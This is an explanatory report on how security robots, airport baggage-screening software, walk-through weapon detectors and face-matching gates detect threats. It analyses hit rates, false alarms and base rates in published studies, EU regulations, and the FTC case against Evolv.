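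Unlike checkpoints, patrol robots must travel between the places they protect. Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, simulated teams of one to 12 robots on three maps. An attacking program observed the robots, learned their movement patterns from scratch in each trial and chose one place and moment to attack. The attack succeeded if no robot visited that place for a set time, between 30 and 180 seconds.

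The program won 74% of its trials against robots that picked each next destination at random, the worst of the four patrol methods. Random choices sometimes left large areas unvisited for long periods, and the program learned to exploit these gaps. It won 64% against the best method, in which the robots divided up destinations by a kind of auction. Across all methods, adding robots cut the program's win rate from 91% against one robot to 44% against twelve.

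Ward and colleagues then recorded three real robots patrolling an office with the random method. The program had 20 minutes to watch and attack, and it succeeded on 17 of 25 recordings when an attack required three undisturbed minutes. The break-ins were simulated, and the program had every robot's position at all times, which a human intruder rarely would. But the test counted any robot visit as a detection, when a real robot could drive past an intruder without detecting them.

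The best amount of randomness also depends on the penalty an intruder faces if caught. In *Patrol Security Game*, Yang, Weng and colleagues (2024) found that a more random schedule lowered an attacker's expected payoff when the penalty was high. With no penalty, the best schedules instead minimised the time the patrol took to reach or return to a place.

*Continuous Patrolling Games* (2020) describes earlier work in which the best patrol, in some cases, stays where it is until a sensor signals an attack. If reliable fixed sensors already cover a fence, a robot may therefore be more useful for investigating their alarms than for driving along the fence all night.

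### From image to alarm

When a robot passes an intruder, its software must find the person in the images and decide whether to alert someone. The most direct method is person detection, in which a neural network trained on labelled pictures draws a box around each shape that looks like a person and gives it a confidence score. But most people on a site are not intruders, so the software also needs rules about who may be where.

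*SafeGuard ASF* (Canh, Viet and colleagues, 2026) describes one patrol system, which Strike Robotics built on a humanoid robot. The system raises an alarm if a person is in a restricted zone, outside permitted hours and not authorised to be there. To check authorisation, it converts the person's image into a list of 512 numbers and compares it with stored lists for authorised staff. A similarity of 0.7 or more, where 1 is a perfect match, counts as a match. Because all three conditions must hold, the rule, read literally, raises no alarm for a stranger who enters the zone during permitted hours.

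Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they work in darkness. A person stands out if they are warmer or cooler than the background, but may be hard to distinguish from a wall warmed by the afternoon sun. To find faults, the SafeGuard software compares each thermal image with a stored one from normal operation and by default raises an alarm if any area is more than 15°C hotter. In one example, a pipe that normally ran at 65°C had reached 125.8°C because a valve was stuck. This example was probably simulated, since the paper's list of the robot's sensors has no thermal camera.

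Software can also compare ordinary images with a normal scene. The robot records each place on many patrols, and the software learns what usually appears there and raises an alarm when something looks sufficiently different. This can catch threats that nobody thought to list in advance, such as a hole in a fence. But the software may also raise an alarm over a harmless pallet left in a corridor overnight, and it may miss a thief who dresses and walks like a member of staff.

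The comparison is also harder for a robot than for a fixed camera. If the robot stops half a metre from its usual spot, an unchanged room looks different, and the software has to correct for that. The software must update its baseline as the site changes. If it does so automatically, a suspicious bag that nobody removes will eventually become part of the baseline.

Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, can describe a scene in words. A person detector might report a person and a fence, whereas a vision-language model might report a man climbing the fence, which is much more useful to a guard. A second program can then assess whether the scene is dangerous, but it relies on the description. If the text mentions a man in a corridor but leaves out the crowbar in his hand, the second program cannot take the crowbar into account.

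### Setting the alarm threshold

All these methods produce a score of some kind, so each needs an alarm threshold. The rarity of intrusions makes the threshold hard to set. Suppose one observed event in 10,000 is an intrusion, and the detector has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Its precision is:

(0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

For every real alarm, the operator receives about 105 false ones. The next table shows what happens as the site raises the threshold. The rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

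| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | False alarms per 10,000 events | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99% | 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| Low | 95% | 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 10 | 7.4% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 1 | 33% |

Even at the highest setting, where the detector misses half of the intruders that it could have caught, two alarms in three are false. The example also uses a high intrusion rate, at which a robot that observes 1,000 events a night would meet an intruder every ten nights. If the site has one intrusion a year, the detector with the 1% false alarm rate raises about 3,800 false alarms for each real one.

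A detector with low precision can still be useful. Suppose each alarm takes $20 of a guard's time to check, and each detected intrusion saves the site $50,000. At 0.9% precision, the site spends about $2,100 on checks for each intrusion it detects, far less than it saves. The calculation assumes that guards check every alarm equally carefully, but operators often become less careful after many false alarms.

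Raising the confidence score needed to detect a person reduces alarms, but raising the similarity score needed to recognise a member of staff increases them, because the software will fail to recognise more staff. Lowering the similarity threshold lets more strangers pass as staff.

Timing limits what any of these settings can achieve. In the storage-yard example, the robot passes during one intrusion in six, so with a 95% hit rate it detects about 16% of all intrusions. A perfect detector would raise that only to 17%. Halving the patrol interval with the original detector would raise it to 32%.

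### Adding a second sensor

A second sensor can remove most false alarms if its errors are independent of the first sensor's. Take two detectors, each with a 95% hit rate and a 1% false alarm rate, at the site where one event in 10,000 is an intrusion:

| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Alarm only if both agree | 90.25% | 0.01% | 47% |
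| Alarm if either detects something | 99.75% | 1.99% | 0.5% |

Requiring detectors to agree cuts false alarms from 100 to one per 10,000 events, a reduction that few changes to a single detector could match. It also increases the share of intruders missed from one in 20 to about one in ten.

Independence here means that when an event is harmless, a false alarm from one detector doesn't make a false alarm from the other more likely. In practice, the same thing often sets off both. A fox is warm and moves, so it can trigger both a thermal camera and a motion detector. If shared causes like this produce one in five of each detector's false alarms, both detectors will give false alarms on about 21 harmless events in 10,000 rather than one, and precision will fall from 47% to about 4%.

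A cleaner on a late shift is a harder case. Both detectors correctly detect a person, and more sensors of the same kind would only confirm that someone is there. Distinguishing the cleaner from an intruder requires different information, such as the cleaning rota or data from a badge reader.

The rule that accepts an alarm from either detector suffers most from shared blind spots, because it relies on each detector to catch what the other misses. Both may miss an intruder who hides behind a container, for example.

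Repeated images from one camera are even less independent. Requiring the software to detect a person in ten consecutive images will filter out brief false detections, but not those caused by a coat on a hook, which looks as much like a person in the tenth image as in the first.

### A robot that describes hazards

In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025) tested a vision-language model on a small wheeled robot in a university workshop and hallway. The robot took a picture every five seconds. One model wrote a caption, another program made a heatmap of the areas that most influenced the analysis, and a large language model used both to classify the scene as hazardous, a conflict (such as a blocked path) or clear. The system could then sound a siren, send an email or place a simulated phone call.

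The system was right in 114 of 125 trials, an accuracy of 91.2%. The paper at one point calls this figure "precision", but calculating precision requires knowing how many of the system's alarms were false.

In a separate test on 196 images, the system correctly raised 82 alarms, missed 15 hazards, raised 20 false alarms and correctly cleared 79 images. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 80%. It detected 85% of the hazards and raised false alarms on 20% of the images without hazards. The precision was this high only because about half of the images showed hazards. If the error rates stayed the same at a site where one event in 10,000 was a real threat, only about one alarm in 2,400 would be genuine.

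The error rates could be higher or lower on a real patrol. In the trials, the researchers placed large printed pictures of bags, hazard signs and blockages along the route, and these filled most of the robot's view. A real intruder might be a small, half-hidden figure at the edge of the image. The caption and heatmap also came from the same picture, so darkness or a dirty lens would affect both, and neither could serve as an independent check on the other as a separate sensor could.

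In a survey of the study's 30 participants, 73% agreed that the robot's anomaly detection made them feel safer. The participants did not test the detector's accuracy, and people can feel safer near a robot that misses intruders. The survey is therefore evidence about whether people accept the robot, not about how well it guards.

In the 125 trials, the system took between 2.5 and 25 seconds to classify an image, with an average of six. It also takes pictures only at intervals, so someone who crosses the robot's view in three seconds has only a 60% chance of appearing in one.

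### A humanoid guard, mostly in simulation

The SafeGuard study comes closer to a security guard's work, but Canh and colleagues work for the company that makes the system. They built a virtual factory and tested the system's responses to fires, overheating pipes and intruders, with 20 trials of each. They report that it succeeded in 88% of the intruder trials, partly succeeded in 10% and failed in 2%.

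These percentages cannot be counts from 20 trials, because 88% of 20 is 17.6. They would fit 50 trials, with 44 successes, five partial successes and one failure, but the paper states 20. The paper also attributes 45% of failures in simulation to missed detections in smoke, 30% to errors in locating distant hazards, 15% to navigation and 10% to communication. Those shares require at least 20 failures, but the reported failure rate implies fewer than two in all 60 trials. The breakdown may include other simulation runs. Until the company explains the numbers, 88% is best read as a rough claim that the system usually worked in the company's own simulation. Even a correct count from 20 trials would leave wide uncertainty.

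The paper also reports a precision of 97.1% and a hit rate of 94.8% for detecting intruders. As with the university robot, the precision depends on how many of the test cases were intruders. If half were, the false alarm rate was about 2.8%. At that rate, if one event in 10,000 were an intrusion, only about one alarm in 300 would be real.

More usefully, Canh and colleagues divide the response to an intruder into phases:

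| Phase | Duration | Time since the robot saw the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the person | 0.15 s | 0.15 s |
| Decide what to do | 0.72 s | 0.87 s |
| Send the alert | 0.35 s | 1.22 s |
| Walk to the intruder | 5.80 s | 7.02 s |
| Intervene | 1.80 s | 8.82 s |

The alert goes out after 1.22 seconds, and the robot spends most of the remaining time walking, so a faster image processor would make almost no difference to when the robot arrives. The robot only challenges the person verbally and alerts human security staff, who decide whether to do more. The timings start when the intruder comes into view, and on an hourly patrol, the wait before that could be far longer than all the times in the table.

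Strike Robotics also tried the system indoors on a real humanoid robot. It found its way around obstacles, detected people, walked up to them and shook their hands. This shows some of the software works outside simulation, but the paper gives no detection rates for the real robot.

### Measuring detection at a working site

None of the works discussed here contains an independent field measurement of how often a patrol robot detects intruders or raises false alarms. The STRANDS results and the manufacturers' figures on miles and hours measure how long robots keep running, not what they detect.

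A site that already has a robot could collect some of this evidence itself. The US rule for nuclear power plants, in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), requires staff to record every alarm, its cause and how they dealt with it. The same log for a patrol robot would show its precision and the number of false alarms per night, but not its hit rate, because missed intruders leave no entry. To measure the hit rate, the site would need to send in people posing as intruders, at times and places that neither the supplier nor the operators knew in advance, and count every attempt.

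## Screening bags when no person views every image

A baggage scanner produces an image of every bag that goes through it, unlike a patrol robot, which can miss an intruder by being somewhere else. At European airport checkpoints, a member of staff called a screener traditionally looked at the image of every cabin bag. With alarm-only viewing, screeners look only at the images that software has flagged, so a bag that raises no alarm can reach the aircraft without any screener having seen its contents.

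### How a scanner builds a three-dimensional image

An ordinary X-ray machine sends rays through a bag from one or two directions and measures how much passes through. Everything along a ray's path affects the same point of the image, so a laptop can obscure a knife underneath it. Computed tomography (CT) avoids this problem by taking images from many directions. Airport Suppliers' *Smiths Detection continues its long standing partnership with Frankfurt Airport* gives a typical manufacturer's description, in which the system rotates around the bag at a constant speed and captures hundreds of images as the bag moves along the belt.

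Every material weakens X-rays to some degree, which physicists call attenuation. For a single ray:

X-rays received = X-rays sent × e^(−total attenuation along the path)

The computer can work out the total attenuation from this measurement, but not where along the path it happened. Rays from other angles supply the missing information. Suppose a slice of a bag consists of four squares, with attenuations of 4 and 1 in the top row and 1 and 2 in the bottom row. Rays along the rows give totals of 5 and 3, and so do rays down the columns. But a slice with 3 and 2 in the top row and 2 and 1 in the bottom row would give the same four totals. A diagonal ray from top left to bottom right distinguishes the two slices, because its total is 6 in the first and 4 in the second. A CT scanner's computer solves the same kind of problem for a very large number of small cubes, called voxels.

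The result is a three-dimensional map that a screener can rotate on screen. Fraport, the company that runs Frankfurt Airport, says this reduces follow-up checks and lets passengers leave liquids and electronics in their bags. But the benefit depends on the scanner at each lane. When the EU eased its limit on liquids for the new machines, DW reported that most passengers in Germany still had to follow the old limit, partly because airports had both old and new equipment.

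### Explosives by material, weapons by shape

Attenuation depends on a material's density and on the atomic numbers of its elements, so the map also contains information about what objects are made of. Explosives detection software groups neighbouring voxels with similar values and compares each group with the values expected of explosives. Some scanners measure at two X-ray energies. Atomic number affects attenuation much more at low energies than at high ones, so comparing the two measurements helps separate the effects of atomic number and density. A hold-baggage scanner at Maastricht Aachen Airport in the Netherlands works this way, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Maastricht Aachen Airport becomes first in the world to operate AI-driven CT*.

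*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires equipment to detect explosives whatever their shape, position or orientation. The equipment must raise an alarm at or above a specified quantity, so the software has to estimate how much material is there. For example, a block measuring 10 by 6 by 2 centimetres has a volume of 120 cubic centimetres and would weigh about 200 grams at the density of TNT, about 1.65 grams per cubic centimetre. The equipment must also raise an alarm if an item in the bag prevents it from detecting explosives.

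Harmless materials can resemble explosives in density and composition. Solid sugar has a density of about 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre and, like TNT, consists of light elements, so software that does not analyse shape may flag a bag of sweets as suspicious.

Material is much less useful for detecting weapons, since a steel knife and a steel spoon can have the same composition. APID software therefore relies on recognising objects. Developers train it on a large library of images to recognise the typical shapes of banned articles, and it marks any suspect item in the image. Smiths Detection's *APIDS* lists the classes that the company's software looks for: firearms, knives, scissors, axes, grenades, blasting caps, ammunition and blunt objects. Such software may miss a weapon that looks unlike its training examples, such as one that has been taken apart.

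The two programs detect different threats, so running both on one bag does not give two chances to find the same one. If the APID software misses a knife, the explosives detector is not designed to flag it.

### The human check that became optional

The 2023 regulation, which has applied since 1 April of that year, treats two kinds of machine differently. With ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must view each image. With explosives detection equipment, either a screener views each image or APID software analyses it. An airport that chooses the software must then act on the results as follows:

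| Result of the scan | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Explosives alarm | Staff screen the bag again with an additional method |
| APID alarm | A screener resolves the alarm to their own satisfaction |
| No alarm | No further check under these two provisions |

A screener no longer has to view an image in which neither program has found anything. Viewing the image was the only human check on such a bag.

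Some companies expect to automate part of the remaining work. In *The Next 25 Years of Airport Security*, Leidos (2026), an American supplier of screening equipment, predicts that "automated alarm resolution" will let staff concentrate on exceptions. Letting software resolve APID alarms without a screener would conflict with the 2023 rule.

The regulation provides for three standards of APID software but leaves the performance required under each to a separate measure, Commission Implementing Decision C(2015) 8005. The EU's basic law on aviation security treats measures containing sensitive security information as classified documents, and detection requirements very probably fall into that category. Secrecy is reasonable because a published list of what the software may miss would help an attacker. But passengers and independent researchers cannot learn from the regulation what share of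 knives a certified product must find, or how many harmless bags it may flag.

According to Smiths Detection's *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, an undated article from before the first European certificates, each higher standard requires better detection and fewer "random alarms", in which the system selects a bag that has not triggered the detection software. Even in an alarm-only system, staff therefore check some bags selected at random. Standard 3 would allow alarm-only viewing with 10% random alarms, and would need a new class of scanner. The share under Standard 1 must be larger, although the article doesn't give the figure.

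### What the certificates cover

National authorities approved the software before Europe as a whole did. In October 2024 the Dutch national coordinator for security and counter-terrorism approved Smiths Detection's software. The Dutch research organisation TNO had tested it against EU Standard 1 and some additional national requirements, according to Passenger Terminal Today's *Netherlands approves Smiths Detection's automated detection algorithm*. In April 2025 the same authority approved SeeTrue's rival product for a CT scanner made by Analogic (SeeTrue, 2025).

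SeeTrue was also the first to receive a Europe-wide certificate. On 8 January 2026, SeeTrue (2026) announced that the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an intergovernmental body that runs common tests of security equipment, had certified SeeTrue's software to Standard 1 on two makes of CT scanner. Smiths followed on 20 April, after a German national approval, when ECAC certified Smiths' software to the same standard for use with the company's own Hi-Scan 6040 CTiX scanner. Passenger Terminal Today reports that the approval covers alarm-only working.

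A certificate applies to one algorithm on specified hardware. Smiths says a company can't change a certified algorithm without having it recertified. This prevents an untested update from lowering the detection rate unnoticed, but it also delays updates for new kinds of weapons. The certificates announced so far show that a product passed but don't include error rates, so a buyer can't use them to compare two products that meet the same standard.

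### Where screeners view only flagged images

Alarm-only viewing is well established for hold baggage, where Smiths says ECAC standards have allowed it since 2015. One reason for airports to want it is the volume of bags. The Maastricht scanner can process more than 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds.

Smiths argues that the method should be "equally effective" for cabin bags. The record with hold baggage only weakly supports this, because the software used on hold bags looks for explosives by material. There has been much less need for software that recognises knives in hold bags, because passengers cannot reach them during the flight.

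There is little evidence of alarm-only viewing in daily use for cabin bags. SeeTrue said in January 2026 that some airports were already working this way with its certified software and had seen "immediate gains" in throughput, but it did not name the airports or give figures.

Frankfurt has the largest deployment on record. Fraport announced in *AI for Monitoring Aviation Security* that APID software was in regular operation on more than 50 CT scanners across all the airport's terminals. Passenger Terminal Today's *Frankfurt Airport deploys APIDS software at checkpoints* dates this step to 22 January 2026. Fraport says the software helps staff analyse X-ray images and that staff make the final decision about items it detects. It doesn't say whether they still look at images that trigger no alarm, so alarm-only viewing at Frankfurt is unconfirmed.

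American airports have tried the method on a smaller scale. In June 2026, SeeTrue (2026) reported that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs US airport screening, had used the company's "image on alarm only" system in a field assessment at Nashville, following a demonstration at Harry Reid International Airport in Las Vegas. In July, SeeTrue (2026) announced TSA certification and installations at several airports serving World Cup host cities. At those airports, the software shows its results on the screener's display, and the company does not claim that images without an alarm go unviewed.

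Airports stand to save on staff. A speaker in Passenger Terminal Today's *SeeTrue receives certification for its automated prohibited items detection software* promises higher throughput "with less headcount", and Smiths says airports get the full savings only if screeners work from a central room rather than at each lane. Smiths also claims that algorithms do not "make mistakes" and have outperformed image analysts in trials, but it has not published the results. A Chinese study describes the mistakes of both software and people in much more detail.

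### A test on 33,819 bags

In *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 33,819 X-ray images from the checkpoints of a major airport, along with the decisions of more than 100 screeners on whether to "reject" each bag, meaning to have it opened for inspection. They ran their own detection software on the same images and asked an expert to judge whether the screeners or the software had been right.

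Regrouped, their results look like this:

| Who rejected the bag | Contraband (8,627) | Harmless (25,192) |
|---|---|---|
| Both people and software | 7,448 | 479 |
| People only | 339 | 745 |
| Software only | 840 | 4,473 |
| Neither | none listed | 19,495 |

The screeners caught 90.3% of the contraband and raised false alarms on 4.9% of the harmless bags. The software caught 96.1% of the contraband but raised false alarms on 19.7% of the harmless bags, about four times the screeners' rate. Huang and colleagues report "false alarm rates" of 13.6% for the screeners and 37.4% for the software because they use the term for the share of rejected bags that were harmless.

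Whether the software is better depends on how burdensome it is to open a bag. If staff had followed the software's decisions instead of the screeners', they would have found 501 more items of contraband and opened 3,728 more harmless bags, or about seven for each extra item.

The researchers combined the software's decisions with recorded human decisions using two rules, without putting the software into a live checkpoint. The choice of rule matters more than the difference between the software and the people.

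### Trusting the software to clear bags

Under the "clear-priority" rule, or alarm-only viewing, the software's decision to clear a bag is final, and people review only the images it rejects. They would look at 13,240 images, or 39% of the total. They would never see the images of 339 bags in which they had correctly found contraband, but the software would send them images of 840 items they had missed.

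Huang and colleagues report a hit rate of 96.1% for this rule, the same as for the software alone. That figure counts all 840 of those items as caught, but the screeners had cleared every one of these bags when they saw the images at the checkpoint. With the screeners' actual decisions, the rule catches only the 7,448 items that both people and software rejected, and the hit rate falls to 86.3%, below the 90.3% that people achieved without any software.

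For harmless bags, the calculation also uses the screeners' recorded decisions, which correct 4,473 of the software's false alarms and repeat 479. For contraband that the software flagged, it replaces their recorded decisions with correct ones, so the published result includes no screener errors on those bags.

The true figure probably lies between 86.3% and 96.1%. Screeners who see a frame around a suspicious shape may well notice an item they overlooked in the unmarked image. To make up for the 339 lost items, they would have to catch at least 339 of the 840, or about 40%. That seems achievable, but the study cannot show whether they would, because the screeners never saw the software's alarms.

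| Way of working | Images people view | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 33,819 | 90.3% | 4.9% |
| Software alone | 0 | 96.1% | 19.7% |
| Clear-priority, as published | 13,240 | 96.1% | 1.9% |
| Clear-priority, with the recorded decisions | 13,240 | 86.3% | 1.9% |
| Reject-priority | 20,579 | 100% | 22.6% |

If screeners also viewed a random 10% of the images that the software had cleared, they would see only about 34 of the 339 lost items. The sample would be more useful for estimating how much contraband the software was missing. This works well when contraband is common, but if the software missed one weapon in every million bags, a 10% sample would include one only once in every ten million bags on average.

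### Trusting the software to stop bags

Under the opposite rule, "reject-priority", the software's rejections are final, and people review the 20,579 images it clears. Contraband gets through only if both the software and the reviewers miss it.

The rule improves safety but requires many more searches. Staff would open 14,324 bags, 5,697 of them harmless, instead of 9,011. Over the 199 hours of recording, that is about 72 bags an hour rather than 45. People would still have to view 61% of the images, so the rule saves them less time than alarm-only viewing does.

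Huang and colleagues recommend reject-priority for places with strict security, such as airports, and clear-priority for places with heavy traffic, such as underground railways at rush hour. They therefore don't recommend alarm-only viewing for airport checkpoints. European standards are moving airports towards it, but with different scanners and software.

The study's estimates of time saved are too generous. The researchers divided the recording time by the number of images to get 21.2 seconds per image for people alone, which may include time spent waiting for the next bag. For the combined rules, they counted an image twice if both the software and a person examined it, which lowers the average. Dividing by the actual number of bags gives 8.4 seconds for clear-priority instead of the published 6.0, and 13.0 seconds for reject-priority instead of 8.1. Both corrected figures still depend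 on the assumption that a suspicious image takes no longer to judge than an ordinary one.

### Contraband that neither found

The 100% hit rate for reject-priority depends on Huang and colleagues' assumption that all 19,495 bags cleared by both people and software were harmless. Their table lists seven possible outcomes but omits contraband that both missed.

They write that the expert reviewed "the images within the dataset", which could mean all of them. If the expert re-examined the 19,495 and found nothing, the result is surprising. People missed about one item in ten of those the software found. If they also missed one in ten of those the software missed, there should be about 38 joint misses:

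339 × 840 ÷ 7,448 ≈ 38

Biologists use the same method to estimate how many animals two surveys both missed. The method assumes that the two sets of misses are independent, but a well-hidden item is probably hard for both people and software to find, so the real number could easily be higher than 38. A count of zero would mean that people caught every item the software missed, despite missing hundreds that it found. It seems more likely that the expert did not re-examine these images, or did and overlooked some items too.

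A few dozen missed items would hardly change the comparison. With 38 more missed items, the hit rate would be 89.9% for people, 95.6% for the software and 99.6% for reject-priority. If 1% of the bags that both cleared held contraband, the rates would be 88.3%, 93.9% and 97.8%. The software would still have a higher hit rate than people, but no rule would catch everything.

One expert supplied the correct answers by looking at the images. That judgement is uncertain, and the expert would also miss any item that doesn't show up in an image. Opening a random sample of the cleared bags would have been a better check. Other researchers can't repeat the review because the images are confidential.

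### Power banks rather than knives

Contraband was in 25.5% of the bags, a very high base rate for a security checkpoint. Most of it was ordinary travel items. Power banks made up 82% of the items for which people rejected bags, followed by cosmetics, liquids, lighters and lithium batteries. Knives, tools, alcohol, mercury and other rare items made up 1.6%, or 144 bags.

All the software's rejections fell into the five common categories. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it was worse than people at identifying rare contraband and that clear-priority could leave a weakness in detecting such items. They do not break down the 339 items that only people caught, so some or many may have been rare. Missing a knife is far more serious than missing a power bank, but a hit rate based mostly on power banks is almost no guide to how well the software detects knives.

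The study's high base rate also affects the workload. Suppose only one bag in 1,000 contained a banned item, and the software's error rates stayed the same. Among 100,000 bags, it would correctly flag 96 and raise about 19,600 false alarms. Screeners would view 20% of the images, compared with 39% in the study, but only about one alarm in 205 would be real, compared with five in eight.

The results apply only loosely to the new European checkpoints. The researchers used flat X-ray images, in which objects overlap, and their own group's software, which looks mainly for common travel items. Certified APID software works with different scanners and looks for weapons, so it may do considerably better or worse. To run a comparable test, evaluators would need to publish misses by type of weapon, use alarms that screeners had actually seen, and search some of the bags that nobody had flagged.

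## Screening people with weapon detectors and face-matching gates

Weapon detectors for people often measure how metal disturbs a magnetic field, because people walk through an entrance in a second or two and few sites would X-ray their own staff every morning. This method reveals far less than the detailed X-ray image a scanner can build while a bag lies in its tunnel. Face-matching gates check identity by comparing a visitor's face with a photograph. Both kinds of machine use a threshold to determine who walks on and who has to deal with a member of staff.

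### How a detector separates guns from laptops

The walk-through detector with the fullest public record is Evolv Express, which the American company Evolv sells to schools, hospitals, stadiums and industrial workplaces. Ferguson (2024) writes in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that it uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. Ferguson was then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which sued Evolv that year.

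The weapon detectors work on the same principle as a metal detector. A changing magnetic field drives small electric currents in nearby metal, and those currents produce their own field, which the sensors pick up. A large object usually returns a stronger signal than a small one, steel responds differently from aluminium, and the currents die away more slowly in thick metal than in thin. Software trained on weapons and everyday objects then matches the signal to whichever it most resembles. If the software raises an alarm, a camera image shows the guard the general area to search on the visitor (Evolv, 2025).

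A handgun is fairly easy to detect because it is a compact lump of metal. A knife contains less metal, and its signal can resemble that of something harmless. Laptops, binders and steel water bottles are harmless but contain enough metal to look suspicious. A ceramic blade would produce no signal at all. In its complaint, as quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, the FTC calls Evolv's insistence that Express is not a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction". That is fair as a description of the sensor, although software that reliably sorted metal objects would still be useful.

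Customers can change the sensitivity of Express themselves. In October 2022, it reportedly failed to detect a seven-inch knife that someone brought into a school and used to stab a student. Officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%, according to the FTC.

If that figure means that half of all harmless pupils set off the machine, a school where 1,000 pupils arrive in 20 minutes would have to search 500 of them. At 30 seconds per search, this would take 250 staff-minutes, so 13 people would have to search continuously. With a false alarm rate of 4%, two people could do it.

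In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting intended to find more knives. The company warned that it would still miss some knives and cause more false alarms, and that customers might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts and divert harmless items by hand. According to the FTC's complaint, these steps make the system more like a traditional metal detector. Evolv (2026) acknowledges that cluttered bags can still raise alert rates, and the company sells a second machine to scan them separately.

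### The case against Evolv

In November 2024, the FTC accused Evolv of making claims it could not support. According to the complaint, the company had advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. School systems made up half of Evolv's business, and its scanners were in more than 800 schools.

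The complaint also concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4) that Evolv had promoted as validation by a "fully independent third party". As Ferguson summarises the allegations, Evolv helped design the test, worked with NCS4 to remove negative findings from the report and sponsored luncheons at NCS4 conferences, without disclosing any of this to customers.

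According to the consumer group Truth in Advertising, a private version of the report, cited by the BBC in 2022, showed that Express missed large knives 42% of the time. The trade publication IPVM obtained the unpublished results and reported in *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* that the machine also regularly failed to detect certain guns and bomb components. These results apply to the equipment and sensitivity that NCS4 tested, so they do not establish the detection rate of a machine on sale today.

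A federal magistrate judge signed the agreed order on 5 December 2024. Under the terms in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs only if they are not misleading and it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have produced that evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts. The order does not require Evolv to commission a new test or publish its error rates, so the company can comply by claiming less.

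In the order, Evolv neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations. In its public reply, it disagreed with them and said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". That statement is hard to reconcile with the complaint, which, in Ferguson's summary, alleges that Express failed to detect guns and knives reliably at average sensitivity settings. The case settled, so no court ruled on how well the machine works.

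The order also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv (2025) reported that 60 of the 65 eligible customers kept theirs. The order excluded schools that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days or had bought 15 or more machines, so the figure does not cover only the most committed customers. Still, schools see false alarms every morning but may never learn about a missed knife, so their decisions to keep the contracts are better evidence that they found the machines tolerable than that the machines detected weapons.

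Evolv's public claims have since become more cautious. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2025, says the software helps distinguish "many" real threats from "many" harmless items. It describes Express as designed to detect firearms, improvised explosive devices and large tactical knives, but doesn't mention smaller blades. The report also says Evolv's products have screened more than four billion visitors, but that number doesn't measure accuracy. Truth in Advertising reports the company's claim that Express has stopped more than 355,000 weapons since 2022, but this figure doesn't measure accuracy either, because nobody counted the weapons Express missed.

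### New York's subway pilot

New York City's police tested Express at 20 subway stations over 30 days, starting at Fulton Street on 27 July 2024, as City Limits reported. The police published the results in a four-sentence statement, after repeated requests from City & State (2024):

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans | 2,749 |
| False alarms | 118 |
| Knives found | 12 |
| Guns found | 0 |

The false alarm rate was about 4.3%. If the machine's alarms led officers to all 12 knives, it raised 130 alarms in total, for a precision of about 9%. The hit rate is unknown because, as far as the statement shows, officers did not search the riders whom the machine cleared.

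The Legal Aid Society, which provides lawyers to people who cannot afford them, called the pilot "objectively a failure". Finding no guns is a poor result for a programme promoted as gun detection, but it doesn't show that the machine missed any. If one rider in 3,000 carried a gun, even a perfect detector would have a 40% chance of finding none in 2,749 scans. The riders scanned may also have been less likely to be armed than riders in general, because armed riders had the most reason to refuse a search. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* notes that the police did not disclose how many people refused.

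The pilot was also small, averaging 92 scans a day across the city. When it began, Mayor Eric Adams predicted that every turnstile would eventually be able to identify someone carrying a gun, according to CBS News. At the pilot's false alarm rate, a station with 20,000 daily riders would have about 860 false alarms a day. The police did not say how long each screening took or how many officers it required, so the results cannot show what a permanent system would cost to staff.

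### How a face-matching gate decides

A face-matching gate asks whether the person standing in front of it is the person in the passport. At a typical border gate, the process runs as follows:

1. The gate reads the passport, checks that the document appears genuine and retrieves the holder's photograph from its chip.
2. A camera takes a live picture of the traveller.
3. Software converts each picture into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face.
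4. The software compares the two templates and calculates a similarity score.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the gate opens. Otherwise, it refers the traveller to an officer.

The system's owner sets the threshold "to implement a policy", according to a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition. The score is not a probability, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person. The same score can also mean different things in two companies' software.

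A *false match* occurs when pictures of two different people score above the threshold. A *false non-match* occurs when two pictures of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

The gate makes a *one-to-one* comparison, between one traveller and one passport. A camera that looks for wanted people, like the one on Dubai's patrol vehicle, makes a *one-to-many* comparison, between each passer-by and everyone on a list. The same error has opposite consequences in the two cases:

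| | Passport gate | Search for wanted people |
|---|---|---|
| **False match** | An impostor gets through | An innocent person triggers an alarm |
| **False non-match** | A genuine traveller has to see an officer | A wanted person passes unnoticed |

A strict match threshold at a border gate lets fewer impostors through but refers more travellers to staff. When the system checks faces against a watchlist, a strict threshold wrongly flags fewer people but misses more of those who are wanted.

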